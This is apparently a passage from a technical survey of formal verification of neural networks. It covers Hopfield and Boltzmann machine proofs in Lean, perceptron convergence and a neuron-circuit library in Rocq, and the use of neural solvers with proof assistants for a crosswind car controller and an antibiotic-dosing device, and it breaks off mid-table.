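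Some networks can take exponentially long to settle. Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2026), in *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents*, study searches that change one two-valued variable at a time and always improve a total score. If the score is a sum of terms for single variables and pairs, this is the same process as the updates of a Hopfield network, with the score as the negative of the energy. They construct examples with 4n + 1 variables in which the search can make 10·2ⁿ − 9 changes before settling.

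With 101 neurons, that is 335,544,311 changes. Another of their theorems shows that a better update order settles the same network within 302 changes. But Cohen and colleagues also describe earlier constructions in which every order takes exponentially long from a particular starting state.

### Stored patterns and recall

To use the network as a memory, one chooses weights that make the desired patterns stable. The Hebbian rule sets all thresholds to 0. For each pattern, it adds 1 to the weight between every pair of neurons that have the same state and subtracts 1 if their states differ.

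Cipollina and colleagues prove that every stored pattern is stable under two hypotheses. There must be fewer patterns than neurons, and any two patterns must be orthogonal, which means that they agree on exactly half of the neurons. Suppose that a network of n neurons stores m patterns and is currently in one of them, p. The pattern p contributes n·p(u) to the net input of neuron u, and the other patterns contribute 0 because they are orthogonal to p. Leaving out the self-connection subtracts m·p(u). In total,

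net_u = (n − m)·p(u)

Since n − m is positive, net_u has the same sign as p(u), so no neuron changes. The same calculation shows that the pattern with every sign reversed is also stable.

A network may be unable to recover a stable pattern from a damaged copy. For example, eight neurons can store seven orthogonal patterns that each contain four +1s. The rule then gives every pair of neurons a weight of −1. This makes all 70 states with exactly four +1s stable, although only 14 of them are stored patterns or their opposites.

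If an error turns one −1 in a stored pattern into +1, five units are at +1, each with a net input of −1. The first of these five to update changes to −1, and the network then settles. If the update order is random, the network recovers the stored pattern only one time in five. Both Lean theorems hold for this network.

The Hebbian theorem requires orthogonal patterns, but patterns in practice are rarely orthogonal, so the evidence about how well they are recalled comes from simulation. Hopfield stored random patterns in a network of 100 neurons and started the network at each one. When he stored 5 patterns, they were almost always stable. When he stored 15, about half led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest to states quite different from the stored pattern.

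He also started networks of 30 neurons, each storing five patterns, from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its opposite, 10% in a stable state with no obvious meaning, and 5% very near a stored pattern. All these outcomes are consistent with the convergence theorem, which does not distinguish between correct memories and meaningless stable states.

### Boltzmann machines

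A Boltzmann machine has the same kind of weights, thresholds and energy as a Hopfield network, but its updates are random. At each step, it chooses a neuron at random. Let E₊ be the energy the network would have with this neuron at +1, and E₋ the energy with it at −1. The neuron becomes +1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^((E₊ − E₋)/T))

and −1 otherwise. The temperature T is a positive number. The state with lower energy is more likely, but neither is impossible. In the three-neuron network with T = 1, for example, changing A in the stable state −1, −1, +1 would raise the energy from −2 to 0. When A is chosen, this happens with a probability of about 12%.

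The network therefore never stops changing. What can settle is the probability of finding it in each state. A set of probabilities that an update leaves unchanged is called a stationary distribution. For a Boltzmann machine, one such distribution gives state s the probability

π(s) = e^(−E(s)/T) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann distribution. For the three-neuron network with T = 1, it is as follows.

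| Energy | Number of states | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 23.4% |
| 0 | 2 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.06% |

To see that π is stationary, take two states s and s′ that differ in only one neuron. If the network is in s and chooses that neuron, the update rule leads to s′ with probability π(s′)/(π(s) + π(s′)). Under π, the flow of probability from s to s′ is therefore proportional to

π(s)·π(s′) / (π(s) + π(s′))

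Swapping s and s′ gives the same value, so the flows in the two directions cancel. This property is called detailed balance.

Detailed balance allows other stationary distributions besides π. If the random choice never picked C, π would still be stationary, but so would a distribution in which C is always +1. The starting value of C would then affect the probabilities forever, much as in the unfair update orders.

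Cipollina and colleagues rule this out with the Perron–Frobenius theorem. The probabilities of moving between states form a matrix M, with one column for each present state and one row for each next state. M is irreducible if the network can get from every state to every other. If M is irreducible, the theorem guarantees exactly one probability vector v with M·v = v. A Boltzmann machine can reach any state by changing the neurons that differ, one at a time, and each change has a positive probability. So M is irreducible, and π is the only stationary distribution.

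No one had proved the Perron–Frobenius theorem in Lean 4 before, so they had to prove it first. Their proof takes a vector x with no negative entries, divides each entry of M·x by the corresponding entry of x wherever that entry is positive, and records the smallest ratio. A vector that makes this smallest ratio as large as possible is the one the theorem requires. Showing that such a vector exists was difficult because the smallest ratio can jump when an entry of x reaches 0, and the usual theorem about maxima applies only to continuous functions. They showed that the smallest ratio is an upper semicontinuous function of x, so it still reaches a maximum despite the jumps.

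They describe the overall result as ergodicity, meaning that the probabilities approach the same stationary distribution from every starting state. The main theorem has four conclusions: detailed balance, a positive probability of staying in each state, irreducibility, and a unique stationary distribution. The second prevents the network from always alternating between two groups of states. Convergence from every starting state is not one of the four conclusions, but it follows from them by a standard argument.

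Sampling runs cannot establish any of this. Take two neurons joined by a weight of 10, with thresholds 0 and T = 1. If both start at +1, the chance that an update changes one of them is about 1 in 485 million, so both would almost certainly stay at +1 through a run of a million updates. Likewise, if both started at −1, they would almost certainly stay at −1. The network has only one stationary distribution, which gives each of these two states a probability of almost 50%, but the runs would look like those of a network with two.

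Statistical tests on the samples do not remove the difficulty. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* that it is computationally hard in general to decide whether a random process is close to its stationary distribution by a given time or still far from it much later. This problem remains hard even when the process is known to converge reasonably fast. The Lean theorem does not solve it for Boltzmann machines, because it does not bound the time they take to get close to π.

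### Weights that settle: the perceptron

In the networks above, the state changes while the weights stay fixed, but training changes the weights. *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem* (Murphy, Gray and Stewart, 2017) proves in Rocq that a perceptron's weights settle under a condition on the training data.

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, is a single artificial neuron that sorts examples into two classes. Each example is a list of numbers x with a label l, which is +1 or −1. The first entry of x is always 1, so the first weight acts as an adjustable threshold. The perceptron multiplies each entry by its weight, adds the results to get w·x, and uses the sign as its answer. Training goes through the examples repeatedly and adds l·x to the weights w after each mistake. It stops after a full pass, or epoch, without mistakes.

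Counting states does not work here because the weights have infinitely many possible values. The proof instead assumes that the data are linearly separable, meaning some list of weights w* classifies every example correctly. Let a be the smallest value of l·(w*·x) over all the examples, which is positive. Let M be the largest value of |x|², the sum of the squares of an example's entries. If the weights start at 0, two facts hold after k corrections.

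- |w|² is at least a²k²/|w*|². Each correction adds at least a to w*·w, so w*·w is at least ak, and w*·w is never more than |w*|·|w|.
- |w|² is at most Mk. A correction adds 2l·(w·x) + |x|² to |w|². The first term is not positive, because the perceptron got the example wrong, and the second is at most M.

The lower bound grows with k² and the upper bound only with k, so the lower bound would eventually exceed the upper bound. Training must therefore stop after at most M·|w*|²/a² corrections. Murphy and colleagues prove a similar bound for any starting weights.

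Suppose there are only two examples, the number 1 with label −1 and the number 2 with label +1. In the form above, they are the lists (1, 1) and (1, 2). The weights w* = (−3, 2) separate them with a = 1, and M is 5, so the bound is 5 × 13 = 65 corrections. Starting from (0, 0), training makes 13 corrections and stops at (−3, 2), which puts the boundary between the classes at 1.5.

Rocq accepts only functions that always stop, but training on data that are not separable would never stop. The training function therefore takes the maximum number of epochs as an extra argument. According to the theorem, for separable data there is a number E₀ such that training with any limit of at least E₀ epochs returns the same weights, which classify every training example correctly.

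Calculating the bound requires w*, or some other separating weights, which training is supposed to find. Murphy and colleagues did not write a procedure to decide whether data are separable, so a user whose training run has not stopped cannot tell whether it ever will. Training took 4 epochs on a set of 150 iris measurements and 275,227 epochs on a set of 208 sonar readings from rocks and metal cylinders. Someone who stopped the sonar run after 200,000 epochs might have concluded that no separating weights existed.

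The theorem covers only the training examples and assumes exact rational arithmetic. It does not guarantee accuracy on new examples, which would require a statistical bound like those of Bagnall and Stewart. When Murphy and colleagues ran a faster C++ version with rounded numbers on the 208 sonar readings, it stopped with weights that misclassified two of them.

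## Organising definitions and lemmas so that later proofs can reuse them

A lemma is a proved statement used mainly as a step in other proofs. In a proof assistant, each lemma has a name, and a later proof can use the lemma by citing that name and showing that its hypotheses hold. A library is a collection of definitions and lemmas organised for such reuse. For example, the proof of the delayer theorem needed induction and several cases, but a proof about a chain of neurons can now use the theorem in one step.

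Without a library, each new circuit means proving the same facts again. Bahrami, De Maria and Felty (2018) kept all the Coq code for *Modeling and Verifying Dynamic Properties of Biological Neural Networks in Coq* in one file, which was enough for four properties. Bahrami's thesis gave each archetype its own record and needed different functions to run contralateral inhibition than to run the two loops. One lemma in the thesis shows that if neuron A fires in a positive loop, neuron B fires one step later. The thesis lists a similar lemma for the negative loop as future work, although B has the same single input and the same condition on its weight in both circuits.

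Near-copies of definitions also led to mistakes. The thesis defines a function `All1`, which checks that a list contains only 1s, and an almost identical `All0`. As printed, `All0` checks that the first element is 0 and then calls `All1` on the rest, so it accepts 0, 1, 1 and rejects 0, 0. The theorem that uses it also refers to the wrong neuron. Bahrami had left the proof for later, so Coq could not expose either error. The 2025 library instead describes a run of n zeros with `repeat` from Rocq's own list library.

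### Four layers

| Layer | Main definitions | What it provides to the layers above |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and lists | Rational numbers, booleans, lists | Arithmetic and facts about joining and shortening lists |
| One neuron | `Neuron`, `NextNeuron`, `AfterNstepsNeuron` | Theorems about a neuron's potential and output |
| Circuits | `NeuroCircuit`, `NextStepC` | The same theorems for a neuron inside a circuit |
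| Archetypes | `Series`, `PositiveLoop` and the other predicates | Theorems about particular circuits |

The bottom layer comes almost entirely from Rocq's standard libraries. Bahrami and colleagues chose their rational number type because it already had a well-developed library, to which they added only a few lemmas.

The delayer result uses the other three layers. Its proof for one neuron starts from a short lemma about the weighted sum of a single-input neuron. The filter theorem and the bound on output spikes also use this lemma. The circuit layer extends the result to neurons inside circuits, and the series theorem then applies it to one neuron after another.

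### A neuron inside a circuit

The theorems about single neurons concern `AfterNstepsNeuron`, whose input list must contain the signals from every source. A circuit's input list contains only the external signals, because the circuit produces the others itself. The function `inp_mult` takes the external signals and the circuit, and adds the missing signals, which are the outputs that the neurons produced one step earlier.

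Two lemmas then connect the layers. If a circuit receives the list `inp`, any neuron N in it has the same output and potential as N would have on its own after receiving the list `inp_mult(inp)`.

For a negative loop with the four-step rhythm, constant external input gives the following rewritten list.

| Step | External signal | Signal from A | Signal from B | A's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
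| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If A were on its own and received these signals, it would produce the outputs in the last column. Its weight for its own signal is 0. The two versions of A start in the same state and receive the same signals at every step, so they never differ.

The single-neuron theorems hold for every input list, so the argument is not circular even though A's earlier outputs help determine its later inputs. A theorem that assumed constant input would be harder to reuse, because someone would first have to prove that the rewritten list was constant.

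Theorems about single-input neurons have two circuit versions, depending on whether the source is external or another neuron. If neuron N repeats neuron M, the delayer theorem becomes

Output(N) = tl(Output(M)) ++ [0]

where `tl` removes the first element of a list. That element is M's newest output, which N has not yet received.

### Where the delayer theorem returns

Bahrami and colleagues prove eight propositions about archetypes, and six of the proofs use the delayer theorem.

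| Proposition | Neurons to which the proof applies the delayer theorem |
|---|---|
| Series | All |
| Parallel composition | All |
| Positive loop, no input spikes | None |
| Positive loop, one input spike | B |
| Positive loop, two successive input spikes | B |
| Negative loop, weights that cancel | B |
| Negative loop, condition on the leak | B |
| Contralateral inhibition | None |

In the loops, the theorem directly gives B's behaviour, so only A needs a new argument. It does not apply to contralateral inhibition because both neurons there have two inputs. Three of the printed proofs name the filter theorem at the start, but this must be a mistake. The filter theorem requires w < τ, the opposite of what these propositions assume, and the proofs' later steps use the delayer theorem.

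This much reuse is possible because most neurons in the archetypes have a single input. Bahrami acknowledges in the thesis that the human nervous system has no such neurons. For neurons with several inputs, the library has only the two theorems about weights that all have the same sign, so it will help less with proofs about more realistic circuits.

### Choosing representations

Storing lists newest first suits induction in Rocq, because the proofs would otherwise need extra lemmas about the ends of lists. The drawback is that people have to read the lists backwards and every function has to use the same order. In the thesis, the function that runs a single neuron treats the first element as the newest, but the functions for contralateral inhibition process it first, as if it were the oldest. The theorems about that archetype assume constant input, so the mismatch doesn't affect them. The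 2025 library uses one function to run every circuit.

In 2018 Bahrami and colleagues stored weights and signals as two lists, and the weighted sum stopped at the end of the shorter one. A neuron with weights 1/2 and 1/4 that received only one signal would silently ignore its second weight. The theorems in the thesis therefore include hypotheses about list lengths. They also require every signal to be 0 or 1, because the signals are natural numbers. Representing weights as functions and signals as booleans removes both kinds of hypothesis but requires the extra argument `len`. Bahrami and colleagues also considered a matrix of weights but expected matrix multiplication to complicate proofs, especially those about joined circuits.

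Another choice is which conditions to put inside a record. Theorems about the record then need not list those conditions, but every function that builds a new record must include proofs of them. `NextStepC`, for instance, supplies three proofs at every step. Bahrami and colleagues left the condition that a neuron's output at time 0 is 0 outside the record, because they may later want neurons that start at another time. They therefore need separate lemmas to show that their functions preserve this condition.

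In the thesis, the record for contralateral inhibition took the two input lists as parameters and included a proof that the neurons were in the state those inputs produce, so the same circuit had a different type after each new signal. The 2025 library keeps the wiring separate from the inputs, so one circuit can receive any input list.

The library also needs its own equivalence relation for neurons, `EquivNeuron`, because Rocq's basic equality, `=`, can distinguish neurons that behave identically. Rocq stores a rational number as a numerator and a denominator and doesn't reduce the fraction after an addition, so 1/4 + 1/4 gives 8/16. Under `=`, a neuron with potential 8/16 therefore differs from one with potential 1/2. `EquivNeuron` compares numbers by value, compares weights only for sources below `len`, and ignores the proofs in the record.

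Rocq lets a user replace a term with an equal one anywhere under basic equality, but for a custom relation the user must first prove that each function involved respects it. The library includes such lemmas for `NextNeuron` and `AfterNstepsNeuron`, which show that equivalent neurons remain equivalent when they receive the same inputs.

Using one circuit type for all archetypes makes the transfer lemmas possible, but it makes individual neurons harder to access. In the thesis, a field such as `PL_N1` gives the first neuron of a positive loop directly, whereas in the library a function searches the circuit's list for a neuron with the right identifier. If it finds none, it returns an empty output list. Proofs therefore need further lemmas, for example that every number below n identifies a neuron in a circuit of n neurons.

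### Reusable mathematics in Lean

In a larger example of the same effort, Cipollina and colleagues wrote about 16,000 lines of new Lean code on Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines. They plan to contribute all of it to shared libraries, namely mathlib (Lean's main mathematics library), Physlib (physics) and Optlib (optimization).

| Component | Lines | Destination and status in the paper |
|---|---|---|
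| General framework for neural networks | 2,400 | Physlib, under review |
| Hopfield networks | 2,000 | Physlib, under review |
| Tools for random processes | 1,700 | mathlib, ongoing |
| Perron–Frobenius theorem | 5,400 | mathlib, in preparation |
| Boltzmann machines | 4,600 | Physlib and Optlib, in preparation |

Cipollina and colleagues describe roughly 7,100 lines of code as reusable mathematics. These lines consist of the tools for random processes and the Perron–Frobenius theorem. The theorem alone takes more than twice as much code as the Hopfield networks. It concerns matrices in general, so it could also be useful outside neural network research. So far it has been used for the result on Boltzmann machines, and wider use depends largely on whether it is accepted into mathlib.

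Writing for a shared library favours general definitions. The framework allows any type of neuron and any type of weight that has a zero. It covers networks with states −1 and +1 and networks with states 0 and 1, so both kinds can share theorems.

Cipollina and colleagues began with mathlib's `Digraph`, in which two vertices are either connected or not. The proof of the Perron–Frobenius theorem had to handle paths, and mathlib had many more lemmas for another graph type, `Quiver`, which also allows several arrows between the same two vertices. They adopted `Quiver` for that proof and then rebuilt the whole framework on it. The network's wiring and the theorem involve quite different graphs. For a network of three neurons, the wiring is a graph with three vertices, while the theorem uses a graph with eight, one for each state of the network.

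Cipollina and colleagues represent weights much as the Rocq library does. They give every pair of neurons a weight, which is 0 where there is no connection. In the textbook definition, only connected pairs have weights, so every Lean function that used a weight would need a proof that the pair was connected. They note that giving every pair a weight may be less efficient for networks with few connections.

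Rocq also has a large shared library, Mathematical Components. For *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) had to write a tensor library for it before they could state properties of networks. Trained networks take tensors as inputs, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. But for a medical device described by differential equations, they could take derivatives and continuity from recently released parts of Mathematical Components.

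### Renumbering a circuit

Two circuits that differ only in how their neurons are numbered behave in the same way, but the neuron library cannot yet use this fact. In its theorem on contralateral inhibition, neuron 0 always wins. Swapping the neurons' numbers on paper immediately gives a theorem in which neuron 1 wins, but this currently requires a second proof in Rocq.

A general lemma could remove such repetition. It would state that renumbering a circuit and its inputs and then running it gives the same result as running it first and renumbering afterwards. Every archetype theorem would then extend to all renumbered versions of its circuit. The renumbering must include the external sources. For example, if neurons 0 and 1 swap places in contralateral inhibition, their sources, 2 and 3, must also swap.

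Bahrami and colleagues describe their planned equivalence relation as a check for a "rotation" that makes two circuits identical. If they mean a cyclic shift of the neuron numbers, the relation will be too narrow, because it has to allow every permutation. Shifting 0, 1, 2 can give only 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1, so it would not match the standard series with a chain that runs from neuron 2 to neuron 1 to neuron 0. Three neurons have 6 permutations and ten have 3,628,800, but a user who knows the right one needs Rocq to check only that one.

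### Joining two circuits

Bahrami and colleagues aim in the long term to verify that every neuronal circuit in nature is a composition of archetypes. They plan two ways to compose circuits, both unfinished. One connects a neuron of the first circuit to the second circuit in place of an external source, and the other replaces a neuron of one circuit with an entire circuit.

Combining circuits is a hard test of a library because every theorem has hypotheses about wiring, inputs and starting state, which a circuit may satisfy on its own but not as part of a larger one.

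Suppose that a series of two delayers feeds a negative loop. In the joined circuit, the numbers have to change.

| Part | Number before joining | Number afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of the series | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Neurons A and B of the loop | 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 |
| External source of the series | 2 | 4 |
| External source of the loop | 2 | Neuron 1 takes its place |

The predicate `NegativeLoop` requires exactly two neurons, so it does not hold for this four-neuron circuit and the loop's theorems do not apply. Applying them here would require a lemma stating that part of a circuit behaves as that part would on its own with suitably rewritten input. The library already has a similar lemma for single neurons.

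Even with that lemma, we could not apply the theorem about the four-step rhythm. The theorem requires every input to be 1, but when the external input is constantly 1, the series passes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on to the loop. We cannot apply the theorem from the third step onwards either, because it also requires an initial circuit. By then each neuron's output list contains three 0s, while an initial neuron's list contains only one. The loop does start its usual rhythm two steps late, but proving this would require a more general theorem.

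The same difficulty arises in Bahrami's thesis when a series of n delayers is joined to a positive loop. The thesis's theorem about the loop assumes the input 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on from the start, but the series puts n extra 0s in front. The thesis reuses two lemmas and the series theorem, but has to repeat the main argument about the loop. The 2025 theorem about two successive spikes allows any number of 0s before them, so a delay does not violate its hypothesis.

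Putting one circuit inside another can change the behaviour. Suppose a negative loop consists of a neuron A, with an external weight of 1, an inhibitory weight of −0.6, a threshold of 0.5 and a leak factor of 0.24, and a delayer B. With s = 0.4, the loop meets the library's condition, since (1 + r)·s = 0.496 is below 0.5, so it has the four-step rhythm. If we insert one more delayer between A and B, A's spikes take one step longer to come back as inhibition, but A does not fire for three steps and then rest for three, as the longer delay might suggest.

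| Step | Signal from B | Potential of A | Output of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.519 | 1 |

A fires again at step 6, one step too early, and then repeats the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The theorem about the original loop and the theorem about the delayer are both true, but together they do not imply the expected rhythm. The extra delay makes the inhibition last three steps instead of two, which leaves more time for A's potential to build up. A stays silent for all three steps only if (1 + r + r²)·s < τ, a condition that appears in neither theorem.

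Each extra delayer adds another power of r to the sum. For positive r and non-negative s, the inequality s ≤ (1 − r)·τ is enough for any number of delayers. The same inequality keeps a slowly charging neuron with a single input of weight s silent, and A behaves like such a neuron during inhibition. A lemma about the single-input neuron could therefore be reused for loops of any length.

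## Trained networks: joining a solver's result to a proof about the whole system

Murphy and colleagues proved that training a perceptron on separable data eventually stops, but not that the resulting weights give sensible outputs on new inputs. Proving that a particular trained network is safe requires reasoning about weights that were produced by training rather than chosen by a person.

The hand proofs about circuits work because each number in a circuit has a specific role. The negative loop has seven parameters, and its proof follows an excitatory weight and an inhibitory weight through four steps. By contrast, a medical device described below uses a network with 9,089 weights and constants, arranged as 5 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and 1 output. The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which adds a constant to the sum of its weighted inputs and outputs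 the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

A proof by cases would have to consider both possibilities for each of the 192 hidden units, which gives up to 2¹⁹² (about 6 × 10⁵⁷) combinations. Lemmas about parts of the network don't help, because no group of units has a task that a person could state, unlike neuron B of the negative loop, which copies neuron A. Retraining also changes all the numbers, so the proof would have to start again.

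Some researchers have written trained networks out in full inside a proof assistant. Brucker and Stell did so in Isabelle in 2023. In the same year, Aleksandrov and Völlinger proved in Coq that a ReLU network can be rewritten as a function made of linear pieces, which automatic tactics for linear arithmetic can then handle. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network verified purely inside a proof assistant has a few hundred neurons, or a few thousand weights. It also reports that the attempts in Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra all ran into slow checking and support only three kinds of operation, compared with about 3,500 in the format of the machine-learning library PyTorch.

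### Neural solvers

A neural solver is an automatic tool that proves or refutes bounds on the outputs of one fixed network. The user describes a violation of a property, such as "the inputs are in this range and the output is above 5", and the solver looks for numbers that fit the description. Any it finds are a counterexample, and if it proves that none exist, the network has the property.

Marabou, the solver used in both case studies below, relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear apart from its ReLUs. It first replaces each ReLU's exact rule with looser linear constraints, such as "the output is at least 0 and at least the weighted sum". If these constraints have no solution, the search is over. If they have a solution that breaks the exact ReLU rule, Marabou picks a ReLU, splits the problem into a case where the unit outputs 0 and a case where it outputs its weighted sum, and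 repeats the process in each case. Many cases can typically be ruled out early, so the solver doesn't have to check every combination. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues report that the best solvers can handle networks with up to millions of neurons.

A solver's result covers a single use of the network, but a controller runs repeatedly, and each output changes the next input. Other automatic tools analyse a network together with its surroundings by computing all the states the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on. Daggitt and colleagues write that these tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. The tools' guarantees therefore cover only runs of limited length, like the guarantee from a model checker that stops after a set number of steps.

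### Two proofs that meet at a bound

The remedy is to use the solver only for the network and the proof assistant for everything else. Let N be the trained network and Φ the safety property of the whole system. Daggitt and colleagues look for an intermediate property ψ, a statement about the network alone, such that

- ψ(N) is true, and
- for every function f, if ψ(f) is true, then the system with f as its controller has property Φ.

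The solver establishes the statement about N. A person proves the statement about every f in the proof assistant, usually by induction on time, and this proof does not contain the 9,089 numbers. Here ψ serves the same purpose as a parameter condition does for a circuit. Retraining the network requires running the solver again, but the proof about f stays the same.

ψ has to be strong enough to make the system safe, weak enough for a trained network to satisfy, and simple enough for the solver to handle. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so ψ can't contain an exponential or a product of two unknowns.

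Others had already split safety arguments in this way. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a motorway car with a neural controller never collides with neighbouring cars, however long the trip. KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for systems that combine discrete control with continuous motion. Daggitt and colleagues describe earlier work by Teuber and co-workers in which a solver proved one half of the argument and KeYmaera X proved the other, but people joined the halves on paper.

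### The car in a crosswind

The first case study adapts a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore studied in *The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program* (1990). A car drives along a straight road while a changing wind pushes it sideways. Their controller was an ordinary short program, and they proved that the car never gets more than three units from its course. The new version replaces the program with a neural network and adds an inaccurate sensor.

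Only the sideways motion matters. At each step, the wind speed w changes by some amount d, and the position p, the sensor reading s and the sideways velocity v change as follows, where a prime marks the new value:

w′ = w + d

p′ = p + v + w′

s′ = p′ + e′

v′ = v + c(s′, s)

Here e′ is the sensor's error, and c is the controller, which takes the new reading and the previous one as inputs. The road is 6 units wide, so the car is on it as long as p is between −3 and 3. The theorem is that if the wind never shifts by more than 1 in a step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road.

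The bound ψ on the controller is

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 for all readings x and y between −3.25 and 3.25

If the last two readings were y and then x, the car has just moved by x − y. With no change in wind or velocity, its next position would be about x + (x − y) = 2x − y. To aim the car at the centre, the controller should change the velocity by the opposite amount, −(2x − y), with an error of less than 1.25.

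An invariant that works uses the position the car would reach next if the wind didn't shift, h = p + v + w.

*At every step, |h| < 2, |p| < 3, and the last reading s differs from p by at most 0.25.*

In the base case, the car starts at the centre with no sideways velocity and no wind, and the stored reading is 0, so all these quantities are 0.

**Induction step.** Suppose that the invariant holds, and let the wind shift by d.

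- The new position is p′ = h + d, so |p′| < 2 + 1 = 3, and the car is still on the road.
- Both readings are within 0.25 of a position between −3 and 3, so both are between −3.25 and 3.25 and the bound applies. The controller's output is therefore s − 2s′ + k for some k with |k| < 1.25.
- Since v + w′ = p′ − p, the new value of h is p′ + v + w′ + c(s′, s) = 2p′ − p + s − 2s′ + k. Writing e for the previous error s − p, this equals e − 2e′ + k, which is smaller in size than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2.

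The position, velocity and wind all cancel in the last line, so the wind speed can grow without limit as long as it grows by at most 1 per step.

The number 1.25 is also the largest that works. Suppose a controller always misses by 1.3, so c(x, y) = y − 2x + 1.3.

| Step | Wind shift | Position | Sensor error | Reading | Controller's output | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
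| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 3 | +1 | 3.05 | | | | |

The car leaves the road at step 3 only because the two sensor errors and the gust are all at their worst. If these disturbances are independent and uniformly distributed over their ranges, the chance of leaving the road is about 1 in 48,000 at each step. A random simulation of 1,000 steps would miss the fault about 98% of the time.

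As with the theorems about circuits, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A controller that equals y − 2x for readings between −2 and 2 keeps the car within 1.75 of the centre, whatever it outputs for larger readings, because those readings never occur. Marabou would still reject this controller if it broke the bound at a reading of 3.

Boyer, Green and Moore also proved that their car returns to its course once the wind has been steady for four steps. This doesn't follow from ψ, because a controller that always misses by 1 satisfies the bound but would hold the car 1 unit from the centre forever in a steady wind with a perfect sensor.

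### One specification for three tools

The training program, the solver, and the proof assistant each need ψ. If someone writes it separately for each, nothing guarantees that the versions agree. Vehicle is a small language in which the user writes ψ once, and its compiler produces all three versions.

For training, Vehicle turns ψ into a loss function whose value measures how badly the network breaks the property. Training lowers this value along with the usual errors. This makes ψ more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee it, so Marabou still has to check the trained network.

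For Marabou, Vehicle has to translate between units. The car's network doesn't receive positions in metres. Ordinary code first converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8, so readings from −4 to 4 become numbers from 0 to 1. If a and b are the converted readings and u is the output, a violation of ψ means that a and b are both between 0.09375 and 0.90625 and that

u + 16a − 8b ≥ 5.25 or u + 16a − 8b ≤ 2.75

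Each alternative becomes one query. A person could easily get these numbers wrong, and would find it hard to tell that they concern a car. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two levels.

Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* shows the last stage, in which one command verifies the network and another writes a file for the proof assistant. In the Rocq version, the important lines are these:

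```
Parameter controller : InputVector -> OutputVector.
Axiom safe : forall x, safeInput x -> safeOutput x.
```

`Parameter` declares that a controller exists without defining it, and `Axiom` makes Rocq accept the bound without proof. The weights stay in a separate file, so an earlier paper on the tool, *Vehicle* (2022), could use a car network with more than 20,000 nodes. The paper reports that this is three orders of magnitude larger than the networks in previous proof-assistant proofs about systems with neural components.

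Daggitt and colleagues have since proved the car theorem in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra. Each translation takes fewer than 1,000 lines of Vehicle's source code, while the connections to training and solvers take some 60,000 lines of Haskell. They could therefore choose a proof assistant for the mathematics available in it, which mattered for their second case study.

### A device that gives an antibiotic

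The second system is a medical device that gives doses of the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals. Its network computes the next dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration changes continuously between doses, so the proof has to cover every moment, not only those when the network runs.

A standard model treats the body as a single container of volume V. The drug enters the blood at a rate given by kₐ and leaves it at a rate given by kₑ. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes the concentration

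C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

This rises from 0 to a peak at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls towards 0. The total concentration is the sum of the contributions of all doses so far, so it leaves out any drug that was in the blood before the device's first dose.

The safety property Φ is that the total never exceeds a limit, C_safe, at any time and after any number of doses. For ψ, Daggitt and colleagues require that whenever the present concentration c is between 0 and C_safe,

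c + (peak of the next dose on its own) ≤ C_safe

The proof is by induction on the number of doses. By the induction hypothesis, the total is safe until the next dose. After that dose, the earlier doses contribute at most c, because they are all past their peaks and falling, and the new dose contributes at most its own peak. By ψ, their sum is at most C_safe.

The theorem assumes that the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, because otherwise the earlier doses would not all be past their peaks. A dose given too early could add its peak to that of a previous dose still being absorbed.

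In the generated file, kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and C_safe = 30, and the doses are 2 time units apart. The concentration from a dose D peaks at about 0.0415·D after about 0.25 time units. The network may therefore give at most about 720 units when there is no drug in the blood, and at most about 240 when the concentration is 20.

The exponentials in the formula are irrational numbers, which Marabou cannot handle. The specification replaces each with a slightly larger or smaller fraction, whichever makes the condition stricter, such as 0.4149 or 0.4150 for a value of about 0.41495. A Rocq package called CoqInterval then proves that the true values lie between the fractions. The whole Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses about 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries, including facts about derivatives that locate the peak. Vehicle trained the network on the specification,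 and Marabou confirmed that the network satisfies the properties. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

The two halves do not quite meet, however. To prove "at most 30", a solver has to look for a total strictly above 30, and Marabou has difficulty with strict inequalities. The generated Rocq file therefore contains slightly different properties from the printed specification:

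| Concentration c | What the generated file states |
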